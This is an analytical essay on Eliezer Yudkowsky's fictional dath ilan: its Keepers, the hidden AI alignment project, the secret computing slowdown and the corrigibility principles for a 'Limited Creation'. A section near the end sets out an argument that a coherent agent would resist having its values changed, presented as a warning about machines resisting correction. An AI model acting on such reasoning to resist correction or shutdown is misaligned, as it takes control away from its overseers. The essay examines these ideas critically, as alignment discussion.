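# Dath ilan's Keepers and the secret slowdown of AI

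## Dath ilan, the Keepers and the texts that describe them

Dath ilan is a fictional civilization on a parallel Earth. Its inventor is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. He has written about it since 2014, at first as a joke and later in very long online fiction. Its people are far better than Earth's at coordination, which means acting together when acting separately would leave everyone worse off. Their technology is no more advanced than Earth's and perhaps slightly behind, according to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry.

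A few generations before the stories take place, dath ilan's leaders realize that artificial general intelligence is dangerous. They hide this from the public, slow the development of computers, and put a large part of the world's talent to work on the problem in secret. Ordinary citizens grow up with slower computers than their world could have built and never hear anyone discuss machines that think. The full account is spread across four sources, written over about eight years, whose speakers know very different amounts about it.

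Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making a powerful AI pursue what its makers intend. The fear is that a system smarter than its makers, with a goal slightly different from theirs, would be very hard to correct. An information hazard, or infohazard, is true information that does harm if people know it or spread it. Working instructions for a weapon are a clear example, but dath ilan uses the term more broadly.

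### Four texts and their speakers

Yudkowsky posted "My April Fools' Day Confession" on the blogging site Tumblr in 2014. In it he "admits" that he is an average person from another world who found himself in Eliezer Yudkowsky's body, with Yudkowsky's memories. He says that none of his well-known ideas were his own, and that he was repeating what every dath ilani learns at school. From what the schools taught and what people never talked about, he infers that his leaders must have been concerned about AI and kept it to themselves. He "strongly hypothesize[s]" that they chose silence, and he calls the silence "conspicuous in retrospect", meaning that he noticed it only after he learned the missing idea on Earth. *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* (Kwa, 2022) collects the passages about AI from this and later texts.

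On 1 April 2021 Yudkowsky took questions on Facebook in the same persona. Ben Pace republished the exchange on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, as "I'm from a parallel Earth with much higher coordination: AMA" (for "ask me anything"). The speaker knows no more than he did in 2014. When a reader asks what the parallel Earth's biggest problem is, he begins his answer with "I'd assume" and infers that it is AGI from clues of the same kind. He describes a lot of ordinary life in dath ilan but explains less about how things work there. Many of his answers amount to saying that dath ilan is good at economics or coordination, without explaining how it got that way. The session also changed some of the backstory, as Yudkowsky and Ravid acknowledge in *Dath Ilan*, the January 2024 version of LessWrong's wiki entry.

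The other two texts are glowfic, online fiction in which several authors take turns posting as their own characters. Yudkowsky writes it under the name Iarwain. He and another author, Alicorn, sent a dath ilani matchmaker called Thellim into two existing fictional worlds. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilani sandboxes* gives the stories' titles as *a dath ilani matchmaker in King Randale's court* and *but hurting people is wrong*. Going by the order in which Yudkowsky and Ravid list the stories, these two fall between the Facebook session and the fourth text.

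Thellim is also an ordinary citizen, but one passage leaves her point of view. In it, a narrator describes a closed assembly, a few generations before her time, at which the highest Keeper asked for the slowdown and the secret project. This scene is stronger evidence than anything the 2014 speaker says, because nobody in it is guessing from clues. However, *but hurting people is wrong*, the thread set partly inside dath ilan, is an early one, and details of the setting may have changed since, according to Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan*.

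The fourth text is *planecrash*, also known as *Project Lawful*, which Yudkowsky wrote with an author who goes by lintamande. It was still in progress in April 2022 and had passed a million words by the time he announced it on LessWrong. Its hero, Keltham, dies in a plane crash in dath ilan and wakes in Golarion, a world with magic and active gods from the role-playing game Pathfinder. Most of the story's information about dath ilan comes from Keltham explaining it to people who have never seen it. He is clever and well educated, but he doesn't know the secrets and has "absolutely no idea" why the Keepers opposed one policy. In a late thread, *the meeting of their minds*, Keltham and a wizard named Carissa Sevar read each other's thoughts, but his mind can show her only what dath ilan let him learn about it.

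### From a joke to a world of Yudkowskys

The 2014 version of dath ilan existed to support a joke about where Yudkowsky's ideas came from, so it needed only enough detail to make the joke work. In the joke, he was an average man from a saner world, and Earth was giving him credit for ideas he had learned there at school.

Yudkowsky later rebuilt the setting on a different premise, which fans call a medianworld. GreaterWrong's *Medianworld* defines this as "what the world would be like if the median person were me", with the normal spread of personalities shifted to centre on that person. Some people in such a world are still much less like Yudkowsky than others, and some exceed him in whatever he is good at by as much as Earth's outliers exceed the average here. The Alignment Forum's entry illustrates the premise with decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In its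 example, an average dath ilani child who grew up on Earth would read about causal decision theory, a standard academic account on which one picks the act with the best effects, and would invent Yudkowsky's own timeless decision theory instead.

The entry also puts the average IQ at 143 on Earth's scale, after an unknown number of generations of "heritage optimization", which Governance encouraged with subsidies. On the usual scoring, about one person in five hundred on Earth reaches that level.

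When a citizen of dath ilan comes across a dangerous idea and keeps quiet about it, one reason is that the typical citizen reacts roughly as Yudkowsky would. Yudkowsky stipulated this premise, and its consequences may be interesting to explore, but it is not evidence of how a billion people drawn from Earth's population would behave.

The change happened in stages, and the early Thellim material predates part of it. In a small example from the Glowfic Wiki, nobody in dath ilan is familiar with the concept of sadomasochism in the early threads. In the later version, the population has an extremely skewed ratio of sadists to masochists, and the concept is an information hazard, presumably because most people who learned of it would discover a wish they could never satisfy. Ordinary citizens are equally ignorant of it in both versions, but in the later one somebody is keeping it from them.

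The screening of history also appears only in the later glowfic, not in the 2014 confession. In the glowfic, dath ilan has hidden its old books and mothballed its old cities to cut itself off from its entire past, for reasons it keeps secret. This matters a lot when weighing Keltham's testimony. He arrives in Golarion with almost no idea what a badly coordinated society looks like, because he has never read about one, and he cannot check any official account of how his own society came to be.

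### The institutions

All of dath ilan is a single society, called Civilization, under one world government, called Governance. Nine Legislators sit at the top, with 324 Representatives below them, and the cities run local governments of varying kinds. The population is about a billion. Yudkowsky and Ravid attribute the low number to intelligence and coordination, which let dath ilan make its technical progress without first needing as many people as Earth did. Governance taxes land values, status goods and marketing, but not income. Having only one government matters to the AI story because no rival state could build what Governance forbids.

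Everyone learns economics, decision theory and methods of careful reasoning at school. Civilization relies heavily on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as estimates of probability. For example, if a contract that pays one coin when an event happens sells for 0.97 of a coin, the estimated chance of that event is 97 percent.

Dath ilan practises cryonics on all its people, and on chimpanzees, freezing the dead in the hope that a later age can revive them. It even runs a service called the Surreptitious Head Removers, whom a murderer can summon to save the victim's head for freezing. They swear not to report the crime, and a court may not consider whether the head is missing, so calling them can't hurt the murderer in court. Keltham says that only about a hundred people a year die for good. Prediction markets put the chance that the frozen will be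 revived at 97 percent, allowing for everything that could go wrong, including the collapse of Civilization. Keltham finds this a preposterous level of confidence about the far future, because to justify it someone would have to make thirty unrelated statements of the kind and be wrong about only one. He still accepts the figure, because the Keepers may trade in those markets and he supposes that the price reflects things only they know.

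Two of the yearly holidays, the Alien Invasion Rehearsal Festival and the Oops It's Time To Overthrow the Government Festival, are drills. The second would keep the population in practice at removing its rulers. This makes some sense as a safeguard, because a world government with no neighbours has few other outside forces to fear, but people can rise up only against things they know about.

### The Keepers

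Keepers are trained in reasoning much more rigorously than the public. They are custodians of dangerous ideas, and Kwa describes them as "people whose job it is to think carefully about infohazards". They also specialize in how ideas affect minds. In *the meeting of their minds*, Keltham is holding himself together by force of will after a severe inner breakdown, and he reflects that a person in that state is supposed to have a Keeper's help in putting the pieces back in an order that makes sense.

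The Keepers act as a political counterweight to Governance. Keltham says they exert influence partly by betting in prediction markets, and that "what the Keepers bid against, largely doesn't get done". In his example, Civilization is considering a plan to teach children more about computing, and the Keepers bet that people "will later vote that was a bad idea". Everyone can then see that the best-trained reasoners in the world expect people to regret the plan, but nobody learns why, because the market covers only the eventual vote and not the harm behind it.

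This is a neat answer to a real difficulty, since explaining why an idea should be suppressed tends to reveal the idea. It also makes the Keepers very hard to check. Keltham says that corrupt Keepers could steer Civilization by the same means, although he finds that the case he knows best does not fit any obvious plan for taking over the world. Ozy Brennan presses the point further in *dark ilan*, a story about the same setting. In it, a citizen called Vellam complains to a Keeper that he has had years of infohazard training and has never seen proof that a dangerous infohazard exists. The Keeper answers, "Would you expect to be told of a dangerous infohazard?" Vellam replies that a small, fairly harmless one would do as a demonstration. His request is reasonable, since a useless order with no infohazards to hide could give the same answer as the Keeper.

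It is also unclear how much of a counterweight the Keepers are on important decisions. At the secret assembly in the Thellim glowfic, the highest Keeper speaks while the Nine Legislators stand beside her. The two bodies are meant to restrain each other, but they had agreed on AI before anyone else heard about it.

The 2014 passages about AI do not use the word "Keeper". The speaker attributes the silence to "the serious people and the shadarak", and says he had to start Earth down a 200-year road towards the "de'a'na est shadarak" before he could find any support for his work on AI. The shadarak look like an early version of the Keepers, since they too help decide which dangers the public should hear about, and the long road suggests a discipline that takes generations to build. The Facebook answer on AGI mentions only "Senior Very Serious People". By the time of the assembly scene, the Keepers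 are a distinct order with their own head, and she brings the matter to the legislators.

The clearest example of what the Keepers are for involves nuclear weapons. On Earth, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. Bernstein, in *Leo Szilard* (1987), recounts that he wanted to keep the idea from Hitler's scientists. He had no institution designed for that purpose to take it to. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German research and urged an American effort, as *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* relates. He was the first scientist to call for atomic bombs, and Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard* (2023), describes how he later demanded that the work stop.

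Dath ilan's counterpart to Szilard, a woman, thought of nuclear weapons and took the idea to the Keepers before she informed Governance. The Alignment Forum's entry covers the episode in a single clause and omits what the Keepers advised and how long she waited. Going to the Keepers first distinguishes her from Earth's Szilard, because it let her get expert advice on whether to tell a government about the weapon at all before she had done so.

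## How the danger was hidden from the public

### The closed assembly

The concealment began a few generations before Thellim's time, when the highest of the Keepers called a secret meeting with the Nine Legislators. Shortly afterwards, the ten of them summoned the 324 Representatives to a closed emergency session. With the Nine standing beside her, she told the Representatives that the universe had turned out "harsher and colder and more dangerous" than people had hoped, and that Civilization would have to turn much of its effort from thriving to surviving. She asked for limits on several major technologies, much more surveillance and a hidden research project.

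She did not tell the Representatives why. According to the narrator, they could in principle have heard the reasoning, but explaining it then would have added a noticeable risk because nobody had yet set up a way to stop information from spreading. The Representatives therefore had to approve the secrecy measures before anyone could safely tell them what the measures were for.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who hear a secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1 percent chance of letting it slip, independently of the others. With nine listeners, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 percent. With 324, it is 1 − 0.99³²⁴, or about 96 percent. Dath ilan's politicians are presumably more careful. But when each person's chance is tiny, telling 324 people is about 36 times as risky as telling nine.

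After making her request, the highest Keeper killed herself and destroyed her brain. In a society that freezes its dead, this meant giving up any hope of revival. The narrator points out that this ought not to work, because if leaders had to die to get their proposals taken seriously, only suicidal people would become leaders. The sensible response is therefore to ignore the death, and a sensible leader would foresee this and not try it. The Representatives nevertheless took her proposal more seriously because of her death, and adopted it.

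One reader complained that they had broken the decision theory that dath ilan teaches its children. Another answered that everyone in dath ilan is extremely confident that Keepers are sane, more confident than they are that the world is safe. When a Keeper does something that would ordinarily be insane, the likelier explanation is that the circumstances are not ordinary. This is a decent answer, but it only justifies the Representatives in believing that she was sincere. Her death was strong evidence that the best-trained reasoner in the world was convinced of something terrible, but it gave them no way to check whether she was right.

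The scene probably comes from *but hurting people is wrong*, which Glowfic Wiki's *Selftopias* lists as the only thread set partly inside dath ilan. It could also come from the other Thellim story, because Glowfic Wiki recommends that story's opening post for background on her and her world.

### What an ordinary citizen notices

Almost everything about how the secret looks to the public comes from characters who grew up without knowing it and worked backwards.

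The speaker of the 2014 confession remembers that nobody talked about nanotechnology, "superviruses" or advanced machine intelligence. He guesses that his world's serious people chose not to discuss them, because he is sure they had enough imagination to think of all three. One missing subject might simply not have occurred to anyone, but that is harder to believe of three dangerous technologies in a society full of clever people. His guess also fits the assembly scene, where the Keeper's request covers "multiple major technologies" and not just computing.

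Schools taught much of the theory needed to think about AGI, but gave other reasons for teaching it. In the 2021 Facebook session, the speaker says the official subjects were "hypothetical aliens and economic dysfunction scenarios". Through them he learned a lot about orthogonality, the thesis that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a very intelligent being may not be kind. He also learned about Goodhart's Curse, the tendency for people who pursue a measurable stand-in for their goal too hard to end up with cases where the two differ. For example, a hospital that rewards short waiting lists may get them by refusing to list patients.

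Aliens and badly run economies make good cover stories because the lessons really apply to them. A pupil who checked the reasoning would find nothing wrong with it.

The 2014 speaker also recalls a surprising amount of publicity for reflective consistency and for the exercise of imagining "an agent which can modify itself". An agent is reflectively consistent, roughly, if it would still choose its own way of making decisions after examining it. He thinks the publicity was meant to get as many people as possible to check the basic theory that the secret AI developers were using. This is his most speculative inference. The assembly scene confirms that the leaders wanted a hidden project, but not that anyone planted lessons in the schools to help it.

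His education left out little more than the possibility of a thinking machine. As soon as someone on Earth mentioned it, he says, he could make "a ton of correct inferences" about it. This would make it easier for a government to recruit people into the project later. It also means that a billion people need only that one idea to work out the secret.

Keltham, in *planecrash*, is an example of a citizen who comes close to the truth but misses it. He has seen the Keepers bet against teaching more computer science to average children, and he finds it quite plausible that the subject damages some people's thinking in a way the Keepers would rather not explain. This theory is sensible for someone raised to believe that some ideas hurt those who learn them, but it leads him to think about what programming does to a child's mind rather than what computers might become. He also says that publishing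 a list of all the Keepers' unexplained bets wouldn't be especially helpful. An investigator would want exactly such a list, and Keltham has decided on his own not to make one.

Keltham looks further only after he arrives in Golarion, a world with gods. There he realizes that he knows no standard speculations about hypothetical "superagents", even though many people could have come up with some and the subject quickly raises interesting questions. He wonders whether dath ilan once had gods of its own, and whether someone had to hide all knowledge of them so that nobody would pray to them. His explanation doesn't involve computers.

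### Screened history

Keltham connects the missing speculation with the Great Screen, his name for the hiding of dath ilan's past. The Screen's purpose is secret, so characters and readers can only infer a link between it and AGI.

The link is plausible, because anyone who knew how fast computers had once improved would notice if they stopped improving. The 2014 speaker, whose dath ilan does not screen off its history, remembers that computing stalled about ten years before he came to Earth, and he counts this among his clues. A government that wanted to remove that clue would have good reason to hide the history of computing.

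Brennan tests this explanation in "dark ilan", which is fan fiction not written by Yudkowsky. Vellam, a former cheese inspector, worked out the AGI secret alone and now lives at the hidden research base. He tells a Keeper that erasing history makes no sense. She answers that Civilization cannot risk somebody starting an independent project to study existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future. Vellam replies that the public already has much bigger hints than knowing whether fire came before agriculture, such as self-driving cars and programs that trade in prediction markets.

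The Keeper then gives a better answer. She says the main hazard is knowing how quickly computers are supposed to progress, rather than the bare idea that a machine could think. Ordinary people believe that computers improve slowly or not at all, and they would learn otherwise from history. Vellam immediately sees that the faster computers developed, the less history anyone would need to hide. Hiding a century or two before the first computer would be enough, and there would be no reason to conceal human evolution. The Keeper next suggests engineered pandemics and nanotechnology, and he asks whether those appeared at the same time as writing.

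Eventually she tells him the story's version of the truth. The universe is full of superintelligences that do not share human values. People in the past made bargains with them, and one of them ran a country for two hundred years. The Keepers hid all of history because they could think of no other way to hide the evidence. AGI is the small, fairly safe secret that they use to test people's character. The story is a comedy in which cats are also secretly intelligent, so I wouldn't take this as a serious theory of Yudkowsky's setting. But Brennan's solution is close to Keltham's guess about gods, and I think there is a good reason for the similarity.

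 Only something about as old as history itself would require hiding all of it.

Vellam's objection is strong, but it does not quite rule out AGI. Hiding all of history avoids the hint that a gap starting shortly before the first computer would give. Old books may also be more dangerous than Vellam allows. Earth's myths are full of gods, golems and statues that come to life. If dath ilan's were similar, its ancient literature would have offered plenty of speculation about artificial and superhuman minds, and hiding it would help explain why Keltham has never encountered any. Still, this is a fairly small gain in secrecy for an enormous expense, so AGI is plausible as one of the reasons for the screen but weak as the only one.

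In *All space became a choir*, a fan-written thread that sends dath ilan into the universe of the game Warhammer 40,000, the highest Keeper's suicide is part of a "true history" that only a few people have read. If the screen came after the assembly, every adult alive at the time remembered the past and had to agree not to tell the children.

### Whether so many people could keep quiet

When the Facebook session appeared on LessWrong, one reader could not see how a transparent culture that fixes its own mistakes could also have a completely secret conspiracy to hold back technology. The reader also thought market competition would expose any limit on computers, and wondered whether the joke was that an AGI had already taken over.

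Another reader replied that the speaker is only an average man in dath ilan, and that the average person on Earth has never heard of iterated embryo selection, though it could change the world. Iterated embryo selection is a proposed way of breeding several generations of embryos in a laboratory and choosing among them each time. People on the fringes do discuss it, but the reader argued that even they would stop if intellectuals understood much better which subjects to keep out of public view. The reader admitted to having found the secrecy the least realistic part of dath ilan until writing this reply.

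The reply explains why the 2014 speaker heard nothing, but embryo selection is only obscure, and anyone on Earth who gets curious can look it up. Dath ilan's secret has to stay hidden even from clever people who look for it. Keltham shows how training could help when he refuses to list the Keepers' bets even though he doesn't know what he is protecting.

Training works less well on somebody who has the idea for the first time. A child who wonders aloud in class whether a machine could think can't know that the thought is dangerous, and nobody can list the idea as forbidden without revealing it. Civilization would need a general habit of taking strange new ideas to a Keeper before mentioning them to friends. The woman who thought of nuclear weapons did this, but she could easily see that her idea was a weapon.

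Some people also work out the secret and disagree with the policy. In "dark ilan", one in ten of those at the hidden base had discovered the AGI secret on their own, and Vellam told no one for two years after he did. Brennan invented the figure, but it is plausible for a population that has learned to notice inconsistencies. Most of these people might well agree to keep quiet. But in a population of a billion, a temperament found in one person in a million belongs to a thousand people, and the secret could get out if only a few of them decided that the public had a right to know.

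The surveillance that the Keeper asked for is presumably meant for them. It makes the secret more believable, but it also means that secrecy no longer depends only on educated people's good judgement. The first reader's point about repair still holds, because even if everyone keeps quiet, a culture cannot use open criticism to correct mistakes in a policy that nobody may openly discuss.

### Consent and correction

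Some information hazards hurt the person who learns them, while others "enable some agent to cause harm", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts it in a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Information Hazards*. The two kinds raise different problems of consent. People can sensibly ask in advance not to be told ideas that would hurt them to learn. But the danger of AGI is that someone will build it, so hiding the idea from a citizen mainly protects everybody from what that citizen, or someone they tell, might do with it.

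Yudkowsky's July 2022 LessWrong post *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* objects to using one word for both ideas that distress the people who learn them and information that endangers everyone. In dath ilan, the Keepers handle both, but a citizen who is glad to have them hold back distressing ideas has not obviously agreed to let them hide a danger to the whole world.

The moral objection is that citizens live with more surveillance and slower computers because of a policy they have never heard of, so they can neither agree to it nor vote to change it if their leaders have made a mistake. A defender could say that citizens agreed to the procedure, since everyone knows that Keepers hold secrets, and that Earth's democracies also run secret weapons programmes without asking voters about each one. This is a fair defence of a small secret, but a voter who accepts that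 Keepers hide some dangerous ideas would probably imagine a few locked files, not a policy that redirects much of Civilization's effort.

Most people might have agreed if asked. This is more likely than it would be on Earth, because Yudkowsky's premise is that the median citizen thinks much as he does. The premise is a weaker guide to people far from the median, and the leaders cannot test the prediction without revealing the secret.

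The elected bodies offer some protection, since a vote of 324 Representatives is better than a decision by ten people. But the Representatives voted without hearing the argument, and the public could not hold them to account for a vote it knew nothing about. Their successors may have heard the reasoning once the controls were in place, since the narrator objects only to explaining it "now". In that case they could act as a real check, although they could not consult outside experts about the argument or discuss it with their voters.

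The Keepers' honesty helps mainly those who already suspect something, because someone who has never thought of AGI has no question to ask. In Brennan's version, Keepers swear never to lie, though they may mislead people with true statements. Vellam notices that the Keeper has criticized his assumptions and his evidence without saying he is wrong, and concludes that he is right. The plan in Yudkowsky's own scene goes well beyond careful phrasing, because it requires researchers to "publicly appear to burn out or retire". A Keeper could keep the oath and still arrange for large numbers of other people to deceive their friends.

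The yearly rehearsal for overthrowing the government keeps the public able to remove its rulers if the secret comes out, which gives the rulers a reason to do only what they could later defend. But the better they keep the secret, the less they need to worry about being removed. The screening of history also weakens this safeguard, because citizens cannot study how earlier governments abused their power or how people found out.

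Later judgement is the only check that does not require the public to know anything now. The Keepers' bet about computer science was a prediction of how people "will later vote", which suggests they expect to answer to a better-informed public one day. That expectation could restrain leaders who care about the verdict, but it would not help if the secret project made a fatal mistake with AGI, because the public might not survive to vote.

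## How computing was slowed and a secret alignment project set up

### What the leaders asked for

The highest Keeper asked the Representatives for "controls and slowdowns and halts" on several major technologies. She also wanted electronic surveillance far beyond anything people had considered allowing, and a secret project that would absorb about a fifth of the world's smart people.

Keltham gives the clearest account of why the slowdown and the secret project belong together, although he only works it out late in *planecrash*, after magic has raised his intelligence far above the human range. In *the meeting of their minds*, he concludes that anyone with enough computing power and the Keepers' suppressed knowledge of how to build efficient agents could destroy dath ilan. Limits on technology keep the computing power scarce, and the secret project keeps the knowledge in one place. He is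 inferring this from clues, but he is more confident of it than of any of his guesses about Golarion, and it fits the assembly scene.

Surveillance covers a gap that limits on chips would leave. Even if computers never get faster, someone can write a better program for existing ones. Inspectors would have a much harder time finding such a program on a private machine than finding a chip factory.

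The fifth was to come from "all the present and future smart people", so the project would keep recruiting in every generation. If "smart" means the top 1 percent of a population of a billion, two million of those ten million people would join the project, or 200,000 if it means the top one in a thousand.

Recruits were to pretend to burn out or retire. If a fifth of the world's best scientists did this within a few years, people would surely notice. Later generations are easier to fool, because they grow up in a world where one gifted person in five burns out and may assume that gifted people are just like that. With history screened off, they couldn't look up the earlier rate. In Brennan's fan fiction, the unusually stubborn Vellam does notice that academics quietly disappear and that nobody publishes on certain topics.

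Recruitment on this scale would also slow technology without an announced ban, because a chip company that keeps losing its best designers to apparent exhaustion will make slower progress.

### Slower chips and one hidden base

The speaker of the 2014 confession remembers that computing stalled, but he had to see Earth before he was "reasonably certain" that his world could have built faster chips. Dath ilan has no foreign industry to compare with its own, so it is hard for people there to tell a policy of slow progress from a technical limit. If chips would otherwise have doubled in power every two years, a ten-year stall skips five doublings and leaves them 32 times slower than they could have been.

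Yudkowsky has described a more drastic slowdown when speaking as himself. In a September 2021 chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said he had written about a world that "managed to shut down all progress in their computing industry" and made powerful computers only in one hidden base. In the Facebook session that year, his dath ilani persona had mentioned only "relatively slow" progress.

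The dates are also hard to reconcile. The assembly met a few generations before Thellim's time, so if it had halted computing at once, the 2014 speaker would have grown up with no progress in computing, but he remembers a stall that began about ten years before he left. Perhaps the leaders slowed chip development at first and stopped it later, when chips came close to a dangerous level. It is at least as likely that Yudkowsky had not yet invented the assembly when he wrote the confession.

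With a single base, Governance has only one site to guard and one stock of powerful machines to count, and the researchers can still run experiments that nobody outside could. But the base also puts both of Keltham's ingredients in the same building. The people best able to cause the disaster work there, so the "maximum-security conditions" that the Keeper asked for have to restrain the staff as well as keep strangers out.

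### How a Keeper's bet changes policy

There was a plan to teach more computer science to average children in the next generation, whom Civilization expected to be slightly smarter. The Keepers bet against it without explaining why, and their bet limits how many people learn to program well.

Keltham does not describe the terms of the bet, but a contract like this would work. It pays one coin if Civilization adopts the plan and people later vote that it was a bad idea. If Civilization never adopts the plan, everyone gets their money back. Suppose ordinary traders have set the price at 0.10 coins, which implies a 10 percent chance of regret. The Keepers then buy contracts until the price reaches 0.80.

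Anyone who still thinks the risk is 10 percent can now sell a contract they value at 0.10 for 0.80, an expected profit of 0.70. If enough traders did this, the price would fall back. Few will, because they know the Keepers are buying and assume the Keepers have information they lack. The price stays at 0.80, and legislators who would have accepted a 10 percent risk drop the plan.

A corrupt Keeper could do the same, since traders and legislators who see the bet can't see the motive behind it. Keltham recognizes this danger, but the refund rule makes it worse than he suggests. When legislators drop a plan, all bets on it are refunded, and no later vote shows whether the Keepers were right. The Keepers can lose money only on plans that Civilization adopts despite their bets, and Keltham says there are few of those.

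Civilization could test the Keepers' judgment by carrying out a few randomly chosen plans they had rejected and recording whether they were right. That would be a sensible way to test their opinions on most school subjects, but reckless with a plan that might help someone build AGI.

### The Basement of the World

The hidden project is called the Basement of the World. Keltham infers that its purpose is to make "a controllable ultrasmart thing", or possibly to breed smarter children who could do the research. If he is right about the children, the AI problem may be one reason Governance subsidizes heritage optimization.

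He also estimates how hard the problem looks to the people working on it. It can't look hopeless, because they are trying to solve it, but their willingness to wait decades suggests that it doesn't look easy. He thinks the difficult part is getting it right on the first try.

Carissa, the wizard reading Keltham's mind, reasonably objects that there are many more ways to get human values almost right than exactly right, so she would expect many almost-right results. Keltham answers with the example of Prestidigitation, a simple spell. Many more spell diagrams come close to working than work, and most possible diagrams produce nothing like the spell, but wizards still cast it. If builders avoid complete failure on their first attempt, they probably used a systematic method of aiming and correcting errors, and a method that good may be precise enough to get human values exactly right.

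He admits that he has not seen the real problem in detail. His argument is a reasonable account of what success would involve, and it explains why the project spends decades on theory, but it gives no reason to think such a method exists.

Keltham also thinks that, in a world without magic, a small error in a machine's design would make its kindness go more than slightly wrong, because a badly written program usually does something much stranger than its author wanted. His example is a machine built to count tiny dolls shaped like people as just as good as people, when the dolls take far fewer resources to make.

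### Checking the theory in public

Some of the theory was public, if the 2014 speaker is right that reflective consistency was publicized to get it checked. He says he learned timeless decision theory through this publicity. He remembers work on "tiling agents" less clearly. That work deals with how an agent can trust a successor it builds when that successor will build another.

Mathematics is well suited to this, because a mistake in a proof is a mistake whatever the proof is for. Keltham's thoughts include a result of the right kind. Let U be what an agent values now, and let V be what it would value if it rewrote itself. While it is deciding whether to make the change, it judges the future by U. It therefore compares two expected values:

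E[U, if it later acts on U] ≥ E[U, if it later acts on V]

The left side can't be smaller, because acting on U means choosing whatever gives the highest expected U. If V would lead to a worse choice by U in even one realistic situation, the left side is strictly larger and the change is a loss. A coherent agent therefore almost never rewrites its own values.

A pupil could check this without thinking about computers. An AI developer would see it as a warning that a machine with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction. However, the public can only find errors in the theory, because only people who know about the project can tell whether the theory fits the machine it is for.

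### A limited AI for emergencies

The Basement has also planned a smaller machine that it hopes never to build. *Insights from Dath Ilan* (Udell, 2022), a series of excerpts from *planecrash* with commentary, lists the passage about this machine as "Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility". An AI is corrigible if it lets its makers correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky says in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that he was writing the principles of corrigibility as ones the Basement project had invented.

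The full text also appears on the Alignment Forum as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. In it, dath ilan refuses to build this "Limited Creation" before it is needed, since people who build a bomb have no right to be surprised when it explodes, whatever safeguards they added. Researchers have worked out the theory in advance so they could build the machine quickly if they had to.

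Most of the principles limit how hard the machine tries. Its task has a definite end, because an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron but not when to stop will flood the workshop. It looks for an adequate solution and stops when it has one. If an ordinary banana will do, it does not design a better one. It puts an off-switch in every device and plan it makes, so that switching off one broom doesn't leave others running. It also avoids modelling other minds, partly because a good enough model of a hostile mind might find a way to influence it.

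The Basement's machine also limits how much remote possibilities can affect its decisions. It measures every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 and does not plan around probabilities below about one in a million. A possibility at that threshold can change an expected value by at most about 0.000001. If the machine can't find a good enough plan without considering something less likely, it stops with an error. Without these limits, a machine that multiplies probabilities by stakes would count a one-in-a-billion chance of something a trillion times worse than an ordinary harm as 1,000 ordinary harms (10⁻⁹ × 10¹²), and remote possibilities could dominate its decisions.

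One principle is that nobody should give this machine humanity's true values, even if they could. A machine that maximizes those values differs by only a minus sign from one that minimizes them, so a small fault or successful blackmail could lead to something worse than extinction. A rushed project is safer building a machine whose only goal is to fill a cauldron.

The list is thoughtful, but Yudkowsky assumes that dath ilan can solve some of the hardest parts. Building a machine that lets people switch it off, without trying to get them to do so, "presents no challenge at all" to the Basement, and he does not explain how they do it. He is more candid about limiting the machine's side effects, which he says is much easier to name than to define mathematically. For example, a machine told to change as little as possible might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died, because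 a survivor would go on to change the world.

### What the 97 percent means

Dath ilan's markets give a 97 percent chance that the people in cryonic storage will eventually be revived. They can't be revived if AGI destroys the world first, so the markets' estimate implies at least a 97 percent chance that Civilization survives AGI.

P(S) would have to be a little higher than 97 percent, because other things could still go wrong. If the revival technology and the storage together have a 99 percent chance of working once Civilization is safe, then P(S) is 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or about 98 percent. Keltham's one mistake in thirty rounds the 3 percent left over from 97 percent, which is closer to one in 33.

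Dath ilan could survive AGI without solving alignment if it revived the frozen with ordinary medicine and never built AGI. Survival implies solving alignment only if dath ilan can't avoid AGI forever or needs it for the revival. Kwa notes that Yudkowsky confirmed the passage means dath ilan would actually solve alignment in 97 percent of worlds, so Yudkowsky seems to accept something like this.

The price could also be too high, because someone who bets against revival on the grounds that AGI will kill everyone cannot collect if they are right. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that everyone dies and, if they don't, a 97 percent chance of revival. Traders who care only about winnings they can collect would ignore the first possibility and set the price at 0.97, although the real chance of revival is 0.8 × 0.97, or about 78 percent. To avoid this, dath ilan would need traders who bet honestly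 without hope of payment, or some arrangement that pays pessimists in advance. Keltham says the figure covers everything that could go wrong, so Yudkowsky presumably wants readers to assume that the market has solved this problem.

The 97 percent figure is a premise of the fiction, not evidence about how hard alignment is. It didn't come from a real market or from researchers with a record of accurate forecasts. At most, it reflects how well Yudkowsky thinks a society this capable would do.

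### Whether chip companies would obey

A reader of the Facebook session objected that the company with the fastest computers drives the others out of business, so progress will stop only if everyone agrees to stop it. The reader called such an agreement "not subtle".

Suppose two companies each earn 5 million coins a year if both keep selling slow chips. If only one builds faster chips, it earns 8 million and its rival earns nothing. If both build them, they earn 3 million each. Each company earns more by building, whatever the other does, so both build and earn 3 million instead of 5 million. A fine of 4 million for building makes it more profitable not to build, whatever the other company does. A company that builds alone now earns 4 million, when it could have earned 5 million by not building. If its rival builds, a company loses 1 million by building too and earns nothing by not building.

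On Earth, a company could avoid the fine by moving to another country, but dath ilan has one world government, so there is nowhere to move. This answers the competition part of the objection well, as long as Governance can detect violations and has not come under the companies' influence.

The halt would not be subtle, because companies have to know about a fine before it can deter them. Their engineers would also know that they could build faster computers. Governance could give them a false reason for stopping, or the Keepers could ask them to stop without giving a reason, and people who have learned to respect information hazards might agree. Secretly recruiting the best designers would reduce the number of companies that had to be told anything. Even so, many people in the industry would know that somebody wanted slower computers. The plan relies on them not talking about it or guessing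 why.

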